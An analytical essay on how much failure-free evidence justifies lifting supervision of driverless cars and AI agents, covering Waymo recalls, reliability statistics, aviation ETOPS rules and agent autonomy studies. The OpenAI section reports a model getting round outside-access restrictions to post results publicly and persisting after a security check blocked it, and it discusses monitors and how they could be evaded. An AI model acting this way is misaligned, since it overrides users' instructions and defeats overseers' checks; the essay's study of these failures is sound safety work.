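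An operator can tell whether the failure is gone only after more exposure. It can decide in advance what to count, over how many relevant encounters, and what result would bring the restriction back. If it lifts a restriction when it installs a patch, as nearly happened on the freeways in June, any failure of the patch immediately puts people at risk. Keeping a safety driver in the repaired cars for a while is slower and more expensive, but it separates installing the patch from lifting the restriction.

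### OpenAI's long-running model

AI agents have no equivalent of the recall report, and companies decide how much to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI published one of the fuller accounts, about the internal model that tended to keep going when it met obstacles. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The incidents occurred during limited use inside the company.

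In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model as part of a public competition, and to post the results only to an internal Slack channel. The competition's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site. After about an hour of trying, the model got around the restrictions on outside access and posted its results there.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Containment could prevent further posts but could not make the first one private again. The disclosure was fairly harmless, but disclosing customer data in the same way would not have been.

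In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and kept trying after a security check blocked it. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved.

The company paused the model and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its recall of them got worse over long runs. It added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing during a session.

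OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It did not say when the first incident happened, when it recognized the incident, or when it paused access, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection lag to compare with Waymo's.

### What a small replay can show

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed what it called a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI considered all the ones they missed low severity. It did not publish the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions caught.

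A replay like this is still worth doing because it tests the monitor on real incidents, which are usually messier than invented ones, and it can expose a useless safeguard with little effort. If the monitor had missed most of the actions that led to the pause, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep the model offline.

The replay test can't provide a reliable catch rate. Suppose the model misbehaved in 15 replays and the monitor caught 12 of them, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 52% to 96%. That interval also assumes the 15 cases are typical of future ones, but they came from incidents the engineers already knew about when they designed the safeguards.

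OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action again in a replay, because of randomness and because engineers cannot perfectly reconstruct the original environment. If a replay raises no alarm, the monitor might have missed something, or there might have been nothing to catch. If OpenAI used the retrained model, some of the improvement could also come from the training rather than from the monitor. To separate the effects, engineers could run the monitor on the original recordings, then run the old and new models many times with the monitor unable to intervene.

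The severity of the misses is also open to question. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and nothing happened. That miss is low severity if the rating measures actual harm. But a repair should be judged mainly on potential harm, which depends on what else was running on the machine, because the next command might not time out.

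The results also omit false alarms. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to interrupt people less. Each adjustment could also make the monitor miss more failures, so the results of the original replay may not hold for the new settings. Engineers would need to repeat the replay after every significant change, preferably including some incidents they hadn't used to design the safeguards.

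### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system to a limited group, learning from what goes wrong and widening access in steps. It argues that testing will always miss some failures, so it is better to find them while few people have access and the company can still pause. It also says that when it improved the model's results on the evaluations built from incidents, the model behaved more safely in actual use. OpenAI published no figures for this, but if the effect is real, the evaluations measured something more general than the incidents.

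Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but disagreed about what the repair had achieved. He thinks the incidents all happened because the model put finishing its task above its instructions and what the user obviously wanted. He argues that iteration can work when a developer uses it to find and fix a common cause like this, but that using it to "patch the marginal issue over and over" builds up to a much worse failure.

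Mowshowitz doubts that the model had simply forgotten its instructions, so he expects better memory to help only somewhat. The monitor catches attempts but doesn't remove whatever leads the model to make them, and a more capable model will get better at evading the monitor. He also points out that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier safeguards had caught the behaviour only afterwards, or how the new ones would recognise behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

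The evidence also has a selection problem. The model openly described what it was doing and announced one breach by posting its results in public. Mowshowitz suggests that this kind of failure may be over-represented, because the company might never notice a model that broke out for other reasons and didn't tell anyone.

Both sides want monitoring and approve of the pause, but they disagree about whether a model that still makes such attempts should be back in use. Suppose a model attempts something seriously forbidden in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the attempts, so ten get through. If the next model attempts it equally often but the monitor catches only 70%, 30 get through. Training that reduced the attempts to ten would leave only three, even with the weaker monitor. OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught more attempts, but not whether the model made fewer, which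 would do the most to settle the disagreement.

Fewer visible attempts would not fully establish that the training worked. Mowshowitz warns that continuing to train a model after such failures may teach it to hide them. He suggests that abandoning the training run and starting again might sometimes be the right response, though he concedes that this is currently unreasonable to expect. A fairer test of the training would use tasks unlike the original incidents and examine both what the model did and what it wrote about its reasons.

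Waymo's record partly supports both positions. Deployment revealed faults that its tests had missed, and the company could change thousands of cars within days. But its cars passed school buses and entered closed lanes again after repairs it had considered sufficient. Patching is riskier still with a persistent agent because, unlike a road hazard, a model that keeps trying may find another way around a safeguard after engineers block the first.

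Based on the evidence OpenAI published, limited internal access with an active monitor seems defensible, because staff could still interrupt a session and the company had already shown it would take the model offline. That evidence would be a poor basis for giving the model to many more people or running it without the monitor.

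## What a record without failures proves

After repairing a failure, an operator usually wants to see the system run without failures for a while before trusting it with more. Good's method estimates the share of unseen failure types from observed failures, so it can't be applied to a record that contains none. The operator can still use such a record to put an upper limit on how often the system fails.

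### The rule of three

Assume that an agent has the same probability p of failing on every task, and that the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on another. The chance that the agent completes n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

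(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 tasks without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

A bound of 1% on the failure rate still allows frequent failures. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A company that gives its agent 100 tasks a day could not rule out that the agent will fail at least once on most days.

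The 95% in the bound is the probability that an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail at least once in 300 tasks. If an operator tested 20 such agents, about one would complete all 300 tasks without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that an agent that passes the test has a failure rate below 1%.

A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. One failure in 300 tasks therefore gives a bound of 1.6%, and the operator needs about 474 tasks in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%. Restarting the count after the failure and quoting only the clean tasks since then would be wrong, unless engineers have changed the system in the meantime.

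### How many miles without a death

The best-known application of this reasoning to driving is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

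without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before they released the cars.

Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo's drives four million miles a week, so it covers 275 million in about 16 months. But driving that far without a death would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. Showing that they are ten times safer would take 2.75 billion such miles.

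The required distance also grows quickly once deaths occur. If the fleet's true rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5-billion figure relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little at that distance, because about 43 deaths would be expected, enough for the approximation to work fairly well. The 275-million figure doesn't use the approximation.

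Less serious outcomes are much easier to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse than they are.

### The chance of lasting as long again

An operator may care more about whether the next month will go as well as the last than about the highest plausible failure rate. In 1993, the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini found that if an assessor starts out knowing almost nothing about a system, and it then runs for t hours without a failure, it has about an even chance of surviving another t hours.

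The calculation is Bayesian. The assessor begins with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. To represent near-ignorance, the prior treats every failure rate λ as equally likely. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after the test the probability density of each rate is t e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average over all these rates:

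∫ e^(−λs) · t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so after 300 clean tasks an agent has about an even chance of completing another 300 without a failure. It has a 75% chance of completing another 100, which leaves a 25% chance of failure in those 100 tasks. The 63% calculated earlier is higher because it assumes the failure rate is at its upper bound, and most of the plausible rates are lower. For a 95% chance of completing 1,000 further tasks without a failure, the agent would need a record of 19,000 clean tasks.

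Treating all rates as equally likely is a strong assumption, though. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates and raises the chance from 50% to 71%. The two priors would give nearly the same answer if the record contained many failures, but when it contains none, the choice of prior makes a large difference, and there may be no good reason to prefer either.

### Adding what engineers already know

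Engineers usually know more than that prior implies, from design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. But this evidence seldom justifies an exact probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the result using the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favourable to the system.

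*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. In its main example, the developer aims for a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that the cars have achieved this. The claim to be tested is only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

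For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior has two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the cars only just meet the developer's target, ε, and a 10% chance that their death rate is just above the human rate, p. The second rate is just above p because an unsafe car is hardest to detect by driving it when it is only slightly worse than a human driver.

The odds in favour of the safe possibility start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by about e^(n(p − ε)), so

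n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of the distance in RAND's calculation. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the target, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the required distance is 476 million miles, far more than RAND's. The result therefore depends heavily on the initial confidence, and 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong claim to make before the car has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The machine-learning software that normally drives the car would be hard to verify that way.

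Under these assumptions, no amount of failure-free driving can prove that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below ε.

The method requires far more miles after a death. By the same formula, a stricter claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles needs about 186 million miles if there have been no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there has been one. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a safe car would now be almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. A death would then be strong evidence that the car is not safe. If the assessor could justify raising that lowest rate to one in 10¹¹ miles, the requirement would fall to about 1.6 billion. It seems odd for a claim about ordinary safety to depend so heavily on a guess about the lowest possible death rate, so an assessor should publish the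 results for several values of that rate.

### When the runs are not independent

All of these calculations count each run as independent evidence. If an operator gets 300 test runs by running each of 30 tasks ten times, the repeats may add very little. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. A perfectly consistent agent would get the same result all ten times, so the record would contain only 30 independent results and the bound would be about 10%, not 1%.

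Favourable conditions can also persist. A car tested through a dry summer may go months without a failure because it never meets heavy rain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated what happens when an assessor has some doubt about independence. In their example, worst-case confidence first rises as the clean record gets longer, then falls and eventually approaches zero, because a very long clean record starts to suggest easy conditions more than a reliable system. This is a worst case, and with little doubt about independence the results stay close to the usual ones for longer. Testing in more varied conditions is the remedy, since a longer record from the same conditions may not help.

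### When the conditions or the software change

A record covers only the kind of work that produced it. Imagine that an agent has processed 300 domestic invoices without a failure, and the company then gives it foreign ones too, which make up 10% of its work. The old record can't rule out that the agent fails on every foreign invoice, so on that evidence alone, the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 1% to almost 11%.

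Less obvious changes can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues test agents with reworded requests, reordered database fields and tools that time out. An office worker would hardly notice some of these changes, and an operator may not think to record them.

Changes to the software or location raise a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is no worse than a human driver. If the developer then replaces the car's software or moves it to another city, the extra distance needed to support the claim again depends on how confident the assessor is that the change did not make the car less safe.

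| Confidence that the new version or city is no less safe | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from the start. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its strict target, but has no such direct evidence about the new one. If the developer could justify the same confidence in the new version, the assessor could start again and need only 69 million miles.

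Even if a system's failure rate has fallen over many releases, its latest release still needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single release can make the system worse despite that trend. The public will encounter the latest release, which has the shortest record.

### When failures go unnoticed

The rule of three treats a run with no recorded failure as a run with no failure. If reviewers notice only a share d of failures, the probability of a recorded failure on each task is dp instead of p, and the bound becomes

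p ≈ 3 / (dn)

For 300 tasks with no recorded failure, this gives:

| Share of failures noticed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | about 2,200 |

Missing half of the failures thus doubles the bound. The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment.

An operator can estimate d by planting failures and counting how many the reviewers find, but the estimate from a small trial is very uncertain. If reviewers find 10 out of 20, the true share could plausibly be as low as 27%, which would give a bound of 3.7%. Planted failures may also be easier to notice than real ones. If nobody checks whether a manager approved each payment, d is zero for invented approvals, and a clean record of any length sets no limit on how often they occur.

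Once a system has failed, the type of failure matters as well as the count. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides, many times a second or minute, whether a car may carry out its planned movement. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. When there were no failures, distinguishing between the two types made no difference to the conclusion. After a single failure, an assessor who didn't know its type regained 95% confidence in the software's reliability too early. In one case, an assessor who knew the type needed about 1,000 times as many further decisions without failure to regain that confidence. The reliability targets were illustrative and the comparison assumes the least favourable prior, so the factor of 1,000 would not apply to an actual car. But the comparison does show that even a deliberately cautious calculation can be too optimistic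 if the log doesn't record the type of failure.

### Records made under supervision

Most systems build their early record while a person is ready to intervene, so that record reflects the system and the supervisor together. It is fair evidence for continuing the same arrangement, but a poor guide to what would happen without the supervisor.

For example, an agent might prepare 300 payments, of which a clerk blocks six. No bad payment is known to leave the company, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate of the agent and clerk together. If all six blocked payments would have been real failures, the bound for the agent alone is 3.9%. If the clerk also caught only half of the bad payments, the bound is 7.9%, and the missed ones either caused no visible trouble or have not come to light yet.

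The number of interventions can overstate or understate the danger. Zhao and colleagues note that safety drivers sometimes take over because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation or find the ride uncomfortable. At other times neither the car nor the driver recognises a danger, and they avoid an accident only by luck. The count can also fall because supervisors pay less attention as they come to trust the system. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject the intervention rate as a measure of safety, adding that judging a company by it would encourage the company to reduce interventions instead of danger.

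### Replaying interventions in simulation

Engineers can simulate what the system would have done without an intervention, which partly shows whether it would have failed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes results from such simulations for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel.

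For each takeover, Waymo gave the driving software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data from just before the operator acted, then simulated the next few seconds. Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have produced misleadingly good results, because engineers had already used these events to improve it.

Waymo then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. An overlap doesn't always mean a crash. If the operator kept going where the software would have slowed down, the driver behind had no reason to brake, but probably would have braked if the car had slowed. Waymo therefore replaced that driver's recorded path with a model of how people react to avoid a collision. If the simulation still produced a collision, analysts estimated how severe it would have been.

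More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but simulating the rest added 27 contacts that the operators had prevented. The cars had actually been involved in 20 contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. A list of actual events would therefore have left out more than half of the 47. According to the simulations, two of the actual contacts would have been worse without the operator. Waymo counted those two as simulated, so its published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

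Operators prevented some kinds of crash much more often than others. Of the 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 were simulated, compared with two of the 16 rear-end collisions. An operator can brake for a car that runs a stop sign but can do little about one approaching from behind. The supervised record would therefore have been misleading about both the number and types of crashes to expect. Five of the eight most severe events, those with an actual or expected airbag deployment, were also simulated.

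The method has limits, most of which Schwall and colleagues acknowledge. Their model gives each road user a single response, but a real driver might be looking at a phone, so some simulated crashes might never have happened and some simulated near misses might have been crashes. Waymo also developed the reaction models itself. The simulations start from takeovers, so they can't reveal a danger that the operator didn't notice and that passed without contact.

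Simulation can't make up for a lack of miles either. None of the 47 events would have been likely to cause severe injury. By the rule of three, zero severe events in 6.1 million miles puts the upper bound on their rate at 0.49 per million miles. That is more than twice Waymo's current human benchmark of 0.21 for crashes with a serious injury or death, though the two measures define severity slightly differently. Schwall and colleagues say this distance is too short to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes.

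Part of the work is easier with an agent that asks for approval, because reviewers can read the refused command and judge whether it was harmful. Engineers can also let the agent continue in a copy of the system to find out what would have happened if the command had run. However, Waymo needed to simulate only a few seconds, while an agent might have continued for hours, exchanging messages with people whose replies nobody can reconstruct.

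### Short tasks, long tasks and freeways

A clean record on short tasks sets only a weak limit on the failure rate of long ones. If an agent completes 300 tasks of ten steps each without a failure, those 3,000 steps give an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate per step. At that rate, most runs of 1,000 steps would fail. To bound the failure rate of 1,000-step runs at 1%, the operator needs about 300 of them without a failure, or 300,000 steps.

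Even this comparison assumes that step 900 of a run is no riskier than step 9. If a failure can begin only late in a run, as when OpenAI's long-running model recalled its instructions less well, no number of short tasks can put an upper limit on how often it happens.

Likewise, a safe record on city streets does not prove that a car is safe on freeways. The roads in Waymo's Phoenix study had speed limits of 45 mph or less, so miles on them could not have shown how its cars would respond to closed freeway lanes. Braking distance also increases with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs nearly seven times the distance it needs at 25 mph, and stopping in a lane when in doubt is much more dangerous at freeway speeds.

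Adding all the miles together hides this difference. A fleet might have driven 100 million miles without a serious crash, only one million of them on freeways. The total gives an upper bound of 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, but the bound for freeways alone is 3 per million. If the fleet then does half of its driving on freeways, the bound on its overall rate is about 1.5 per million miles, 50 times the bound calculated from the total.

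## The evidence required before supervision is removed

A record without failures puts an upper bound on a system's likely failure rate. Somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable, where the system may operate at that rate, and what happens if the rate rises. Aviation regulators settled these questions with published numbers when they allowed twin-engine airliners to fly farther from airports.

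### Twin-engine airliners

From 1953, US rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, because an aircraft that loses one engine has to land before it loses the other. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). Because the pilots stayed on board, this is a precedent for widening an operating scope, and only indirectly for removing a supervisor.

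The FAA's *Appendix K*, part of the certification rules for large airliners, sets the reliability that each combination of aircraft and engine must reach. On the standard path to approval, the combination must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours worldwide, although the FAA can accept fewer. The manufacturer then calculates how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months. Airlines operating under this approval monitor their own fleets in the same way and must investigate if the rate gets too high.

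| Maximum flying time to an airport on one engine | Highest worldwide rate for approval, per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's own rate above which it must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the 120-minute limit, a manufacturer with a rate above 0.02 must also list changes that would bring it down to 0.02. Airlines need their own experience too. Originally, an airline had to operate the aircraft for 12 months before flying under the 120-minute limit, then fly under that limit for another 12 months before moving to 180 minutes.

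The permitted engine shutdown rate falls faster than the permitted diversion time grows, so the calculated risk of losing both engines is lower at the longer limit. An eight-hour flight in a twin-engine aircraft is 16 engine-hours. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance of losing one engine is 0.0008, and the chance of losing the other during a two-hour diversion is 0.0001. Multiplying them gives one double failure in 12.5 million flights. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and a three-hour diversion, the result is one in 52 million.

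This calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, but a mechanic could disable both by making the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit, and to use extra people and checks when they can't avoid it. An operator who relies on two monitors built on the same language model has a similar problem.

Exceeding a threshold leads to an investigation, but the FAA says it will not withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. In a small fleet, a single shutdown can push the rate over the threshold. An airline that has one shutdown in a year of 20,000 engine-hours has a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 180-minute limit of 0.03. If the airline's maintenance caused the problem, the FAA may reduce how far from an airport the airline can fly.

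Engine shutdowns suit this kind of rule unusually well. They are easy to recognise, and aircraft normally survive them. They are also frequent enough to count, since a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours would produce about five in 250,000 engine-hours. A fairly simple calculation then links a shutdown to the risk of a serious accident. Hard braking in cars and failed tool calls in agents are also easy to count, but nobody can calculate the risk of a serious accident from them in the same way.

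The FAA also lets manufacturers replace most or all of the service experience with design analysis, long tests and a system for tracking every problem to its resolution. Airlines have a similar shortcut, and most later approvals used it. These shortcuts are weak support for letting cars or agents skip a long supervised record, because the FAA developed them after years of experience with comparable engines. Manufacturers can also take an engine apart after a test to look for wear, while developers can't inspect a language model in an equivalent way.

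### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses, instead of a single measure like the shutdown rate, to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company conducts this review before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

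The criteria fall roughly into three groups. The last column classifies each one by what its description mainly depends on.

| Question | Criterion | What reviewers examine | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did engineers find the hazards and meet the requirements? | System safety | Causes of hazards, their probability and worst plausible harm | Completed process, judgement |
| | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and what it could do | Judgement |
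| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passed its test, and the risk from those that did not | Test results, judgement |
| How well will the new version drive? | Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users start | Measured threshold |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers | Measured comparison |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Measured threshold |
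| | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations | Measured threshold, some judgement |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement informed by measurements |
| | High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury | Mostly judgement |
| Will staff deal with the remaining problems? | Conservative severity estimates | Each reported bug, rated by its worst plausible result | Completed process |
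| | Risk management | Unresolved risks and whether staff meet deadlines for them | Completed process, judgement |
| | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers and suspend the service | Process, judgement |

Four of the twelve depend mainly on comparing performance with a number. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the system with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, which is a harder standard than the average human driver. The system must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios.

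Several of the other criteria also concern new kinds of failure. In the high-severity assessment, reviewers consider how quickly they are still finding new scenarios that could cause serious injury. This resembles Good's estimate of unseen failure types, although Waymo describes it as qualitative. When staff rate bugs, they also consider whether the problem is new.

Waymo has no formula for combining the results. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number, so reviewers weigh the evidence as a whole. No criterion has formal priority, but a single event can still stop a release or restrict the service, and Favarò and colleagues say that both have happened.

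That approach is reasonable for a complex system, but it is hard for outsiders to check because Waymo's paper doesn't give the numerical targets. They can't tell whether a release passed comfortably, passed narrowly, or was approved despite a weak score.

Three levels of Waymo staff take part in the decision. An owner for each method proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders recommends whether to approve the release, and the Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing a disappointing result. A separate team, also made up of Waymo employees, checks the process and writes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

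The board can approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog or introducing the software to the fleet in stages. It also sets a maximum mileage, divided among cities, to protect people if the review was wrong. Suppose Waymo expects one serious crash per 100 million miles and allows the new version 10 million miles. It would expect 0.1 serious crashes, or about one if the true rate were ten times the predicted rate.

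Such errors do occur. Waymo says it applies this review to safety-relevant updates, which implies that the August 2025 release behind the school-bus recall went through it. If so, either the rules-of-the-road tests did not reproduce the fault or it was given too little weight.

### A good average and a specific danger

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also gives the developer considerable freedom to define what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the standard treats a vehicle as safe if the remaining risk is acceptable according to its safety case, which the developer writes. The standard limits this freedom with long lists of topics to consider, and strongly recommends assessing risks in total as well as one at a time.

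A safety case can become wrong after deployment. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim still holds. Suppose a developer claims that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000. The indicator is the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass. If that share rises above the limit, the claim has failed, even if the cars have hit nobody and their overall crash rate is low.

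Philip Koopman, who co-wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that a good average record does not excuse specific dangerous behaviour. People already judge human drivers this way. Someone who has driven safely for 30 years still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 serious injuries on certain roads and a driverless fleet causes 20. Five of the 20 come from a known fault near schools that engineers could repair. The 80% reduction does not justify accepting those five injuries, and the children who suffer them may not be the people who benefit from the other improvements.

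The opposing argument is that if the operator stops the whole fleet until it repairs the fault, the human drivers who replace it will cause more injuries. That can justify continuing most of the service, but not the faulty behaviour if the operator can avoid it, for example by keeping the cars away from schools at certain hours. The trade-off is difficult only when no such narrow restriction is available.

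Favarò and colleagues at Waymo agree that good overall crash statistics are not enough, and that a developer also needs acceptable behaviour in individual events. But Waymo's review usually treats a bad result on one criterion as one consideration among many, whereas Koopman's principle implies that some behaviours should block approval whatever the other results are. Koopman's approach seems better for behaviours that are clearly forbidden and easy to count. California regulators effectively applied it when they banned Waymo from freeways without waiting for a crash.

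### What the public can check

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows how little an operator may have to disclose before removing supervision. Tesla at first put employees in the cars as safety monitors who could intervene, and later removed them. It often redacted its crash descriptions and published too little mileage data to calculate a crash rate, so outsiders could not judge from the public record whether the cars were ready to run without monitors. Tesla may have had good internal evidence, but removing the monitors does not show that it did.

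California requires developers to pass through stages. The state approved its current rules in April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. Automotive Fleet summarises the sequence for cars and other light vehicles:

1. The developer tests with a safety driver for at least 50,000 miles.
2. It tests without a driver for at least another 50,000 miles.
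3. It applies for commercial deployment, with a structured safety case that covers hardware, software and operations.

Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each testing stage. The sequence of stages prevents a company from going straight to driverless service, but 50,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in about two hours, is too short to show that a car is safe. The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have about a 36% chance of finishing the stage without a crash.

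The mileage requirement helps expose major problems, and the safety case has to supply the rest of the argument. The value of the safety case depends on how critically the DMV's staff examine it and whether they ask for the data behind its claims.

The new rules also help regulators find dangerous behaviour that has not caused a crash. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices won't reveal violations that officers don't see, but they give the regulator evidence that the operator doesn't control. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour, and companies must report more of their system failures.

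### How users remove supervision from agents

Agents have no comparable permit stages. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, individual users decided how much to supervise Claude Code. As they gained experience, the share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled, and interruptions rose to about 9% of turns. Nobody checked whether that experience justified the users' growing confidence.

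In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they provide context or corrections in about 3% of turns. This shows that they are paying some attention, but not how many errors they miss, which is what matters when they stop approving each action.

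On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

The agents provide part of the oversight themselves by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is a useful safeguard if it asks at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. The payment agent that invented a manager's approval, for example, had no uncertainty that would have prompted it to ask.

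### Could agents handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes from two main pieces of evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily from October 2025 to January 2026, with no sudden jumps when new models came out. If autonomy had depended only on capability, each release should have caused a jump, so this is fair evidence that users were not using all of the capability they already had. But the measure covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, and those have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. A turn can also last longer because the agent is slow or the task is bigger.

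When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, but the software and the tasks were also changing, so these figures don't show that removing people was harmless. Anthropic does not give the underlying success rates, and a rate that doubled from 20% to 40% would still leave most attempts unsuccessful. Claude also decided which sessions had succeeded.

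Neither result measures how much damage agents do when they fail. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls on its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in its sample. If irreversible calls occurred at random, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents may make none while a few make them often.

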